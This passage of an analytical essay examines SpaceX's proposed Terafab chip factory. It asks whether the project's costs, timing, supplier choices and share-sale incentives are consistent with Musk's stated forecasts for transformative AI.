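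Tesla has committed more firmly to buying chips than to making them. In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips through the end of 2033, and Musk confirmed that Tesla was the customer. The contract is worth almost as much as the first phase of Terafab, and it runs six years past the latest date Musk has given for AI that can do anything digital.

### Why plan it at all

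Terafab would take years to earn anything, and most of it would not exist until the 2030s. If transformative AI would make it worthless, investing in it implies expecting that AI at least seven years after the money is spent, the figure calculated above for a TSMC fab. SpaceX would spend most of the first phase's budget around 2028, so on that assumption Musk would have to expect transformative AI no earlier than about 2035. A new operator would probably earn less than TSMC, which would make the date even later.

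On the same figures, however, even if transformative AI arrived before SpaceX spent the money, a fab that kept 60 percent of its normal earnings would still be worth building. So the schedule conflicts with Musk's dates for transformative AI only if he expects AI to make chips much less valuable, and he says the opposite.

**Scarce chips after AGI.** On the August call, Musk said that memory output was growing by about 20 percent a year and demand by 200 percent. If both rates lasted three years, supply would rise to 1.7 times its present level and demand to 27 times. He also thought even Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, might eventually run AI comparable to a human engineer. In terms of the earlier model, he expects k to be high even for old chips.

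SpaceX's building plans fit this belief. Musk expects the company to have 5 to 10 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2027, probably closer to 10, but about 15 gigawatts of power and cooling. With the spare power, SpaceX could add new chips without scrapping old ones, which would help the old chips hold their value. Musk gives the same reason for building the factory. Mujtaba reports in *Elon Musk Tells TSMC's CEO That Terafab Wouldn't Exist* that Musk told TSMC's chief executive he would not have started Terafab if TSMC could have met his demand.

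SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said on the call that new computing equipment earns back its cost in less than a year. A TSMC fab running at full capacity takes about six years from groundbreaking to do the same. If SpaceX could buy as many accelerators as it wanted at today's prices, it would do much better to buy those than to build a fab. In the second quarter, $15.8 billion of its $18.4 billion in capital spending went to AI computing. So a fab makes sense only if SpaceX expects to run out of chips to buy, or expects other companies to take most of the profit when chips are scarce.

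This explanation is weakest on timing. If AI can do nearly any digital task by 2028, other companies could use it to expand their own factories, and the shortage might be over by the time phase 2 peaks in 2032. Musk would probably answer that demand has no practical limit, so a surplus of chips in 2035 is not a concern. He told investors that factories on the Moon could one day let humanity send into space a thousand times as much intelligence, measured against the Earth's economy.

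SpaceX's choice of supplier, however, suggests that Terafab is not part of its plans for the next few years. The company warned in its prospectus that it might have no other source of enough chips if Terafab failed. Two months later, Musk said SpaceX would build exclusively on Nvidia's hardware, including in the AI satellites it plans to start launching in 2027. SpaceX could still buy Nvidia's chips now and make its own in 2030.

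SpaceX could also sign the county agreement without expecting to build much. Suppose that SpaceX will know in two years whether the first phase is worth building, and that if it is, the factory will be worth 10 percent more than its $16.8 billion cost. The gain would be $1.7 billion, or $1.4 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent. A 1 percent chance of that gain is worth $14 million, so paying $10 million to keep the option open would make sense even if Musk were 99 percent sure that he would never build Terafab.

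If SpaceX had also paid $1 billion in nonrefundable deposits on machines, the project would need a 73 percent chance of going ahead to justify the total. The value of the machine orders, which SpaceX has not published, would therefore be much better evidence of Musk's intentions than the $119 billion is.

SpaceX had a clear financial interest in announcing Terafab early and making it sound large. It sold shares to the public in June 2026, less than three months after Musk presented the project, and raised about $85.7 billion after costs. Terafab's cost in public documents had risen to $119 billion in May. SpaceX mentioned the project 51 times in its final prospectus but only once in the audited accounts. If Terafab made investors willing to pay 0.1 percent more for the shares, SpaceX raised an extra $86 million, more than eight times what it would have cost to leave the county agreement.

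Since its share sale, SpaceX has obtained state tax agreements, filed construction permits and reportedly ordered machines, none of which it would have needed if Terafab were only a story for investors. Fortune (2026) reported that by early August the share price had fallen by roughly half from its June peak, and that investors were worried about the company's spending and that Musk had oversold its prospects. Another expensive project could therefore have hurt the shares as easily as helped them. But SpaceX may want to sell more stock, and a merger with Tesla would probably be paid for in shares, so Musk still has reason to keep the plan going. When an analyst on the August call asked about the capital Terafab would need, Johnsen answered with spending for the whole company, and neither he nor Musk gave a figure for the factory.

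Fear of a chip shortage best explains why Musk wants a fab, because it fits his statements about AI and how SpaceX buys hardware. Easy exit terms explain why he could commit to a site before he had a signed license or an agreement on who would pay. The share offering may partly explain the size and timing of the announcements. Musk may privately expect transformative AI later than he says, but assuming this explains little more, since he would have the same reasons to act if he believed the dates he gives publicly.

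An observer should therefore learn little from Terafab so far. Suppose 30 percent of owners in SpaceX's position would have gone this far if they expected transformative AI in the late 2030s, and 25 percent if they expected it before 2030. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which raises the probability of a long horizon from 50 to 55 percent. Spending $16.8 billion on the first phase would raise it further only if that spending were harder to explain for someone who expects AGI soon, and Musk's views on the value of chips make it easy to explain. SpaceX would provide stronger evidence of a long horizon if it chose the factory over accelerators that it could buy immediately and that would pay for themselves within a year.
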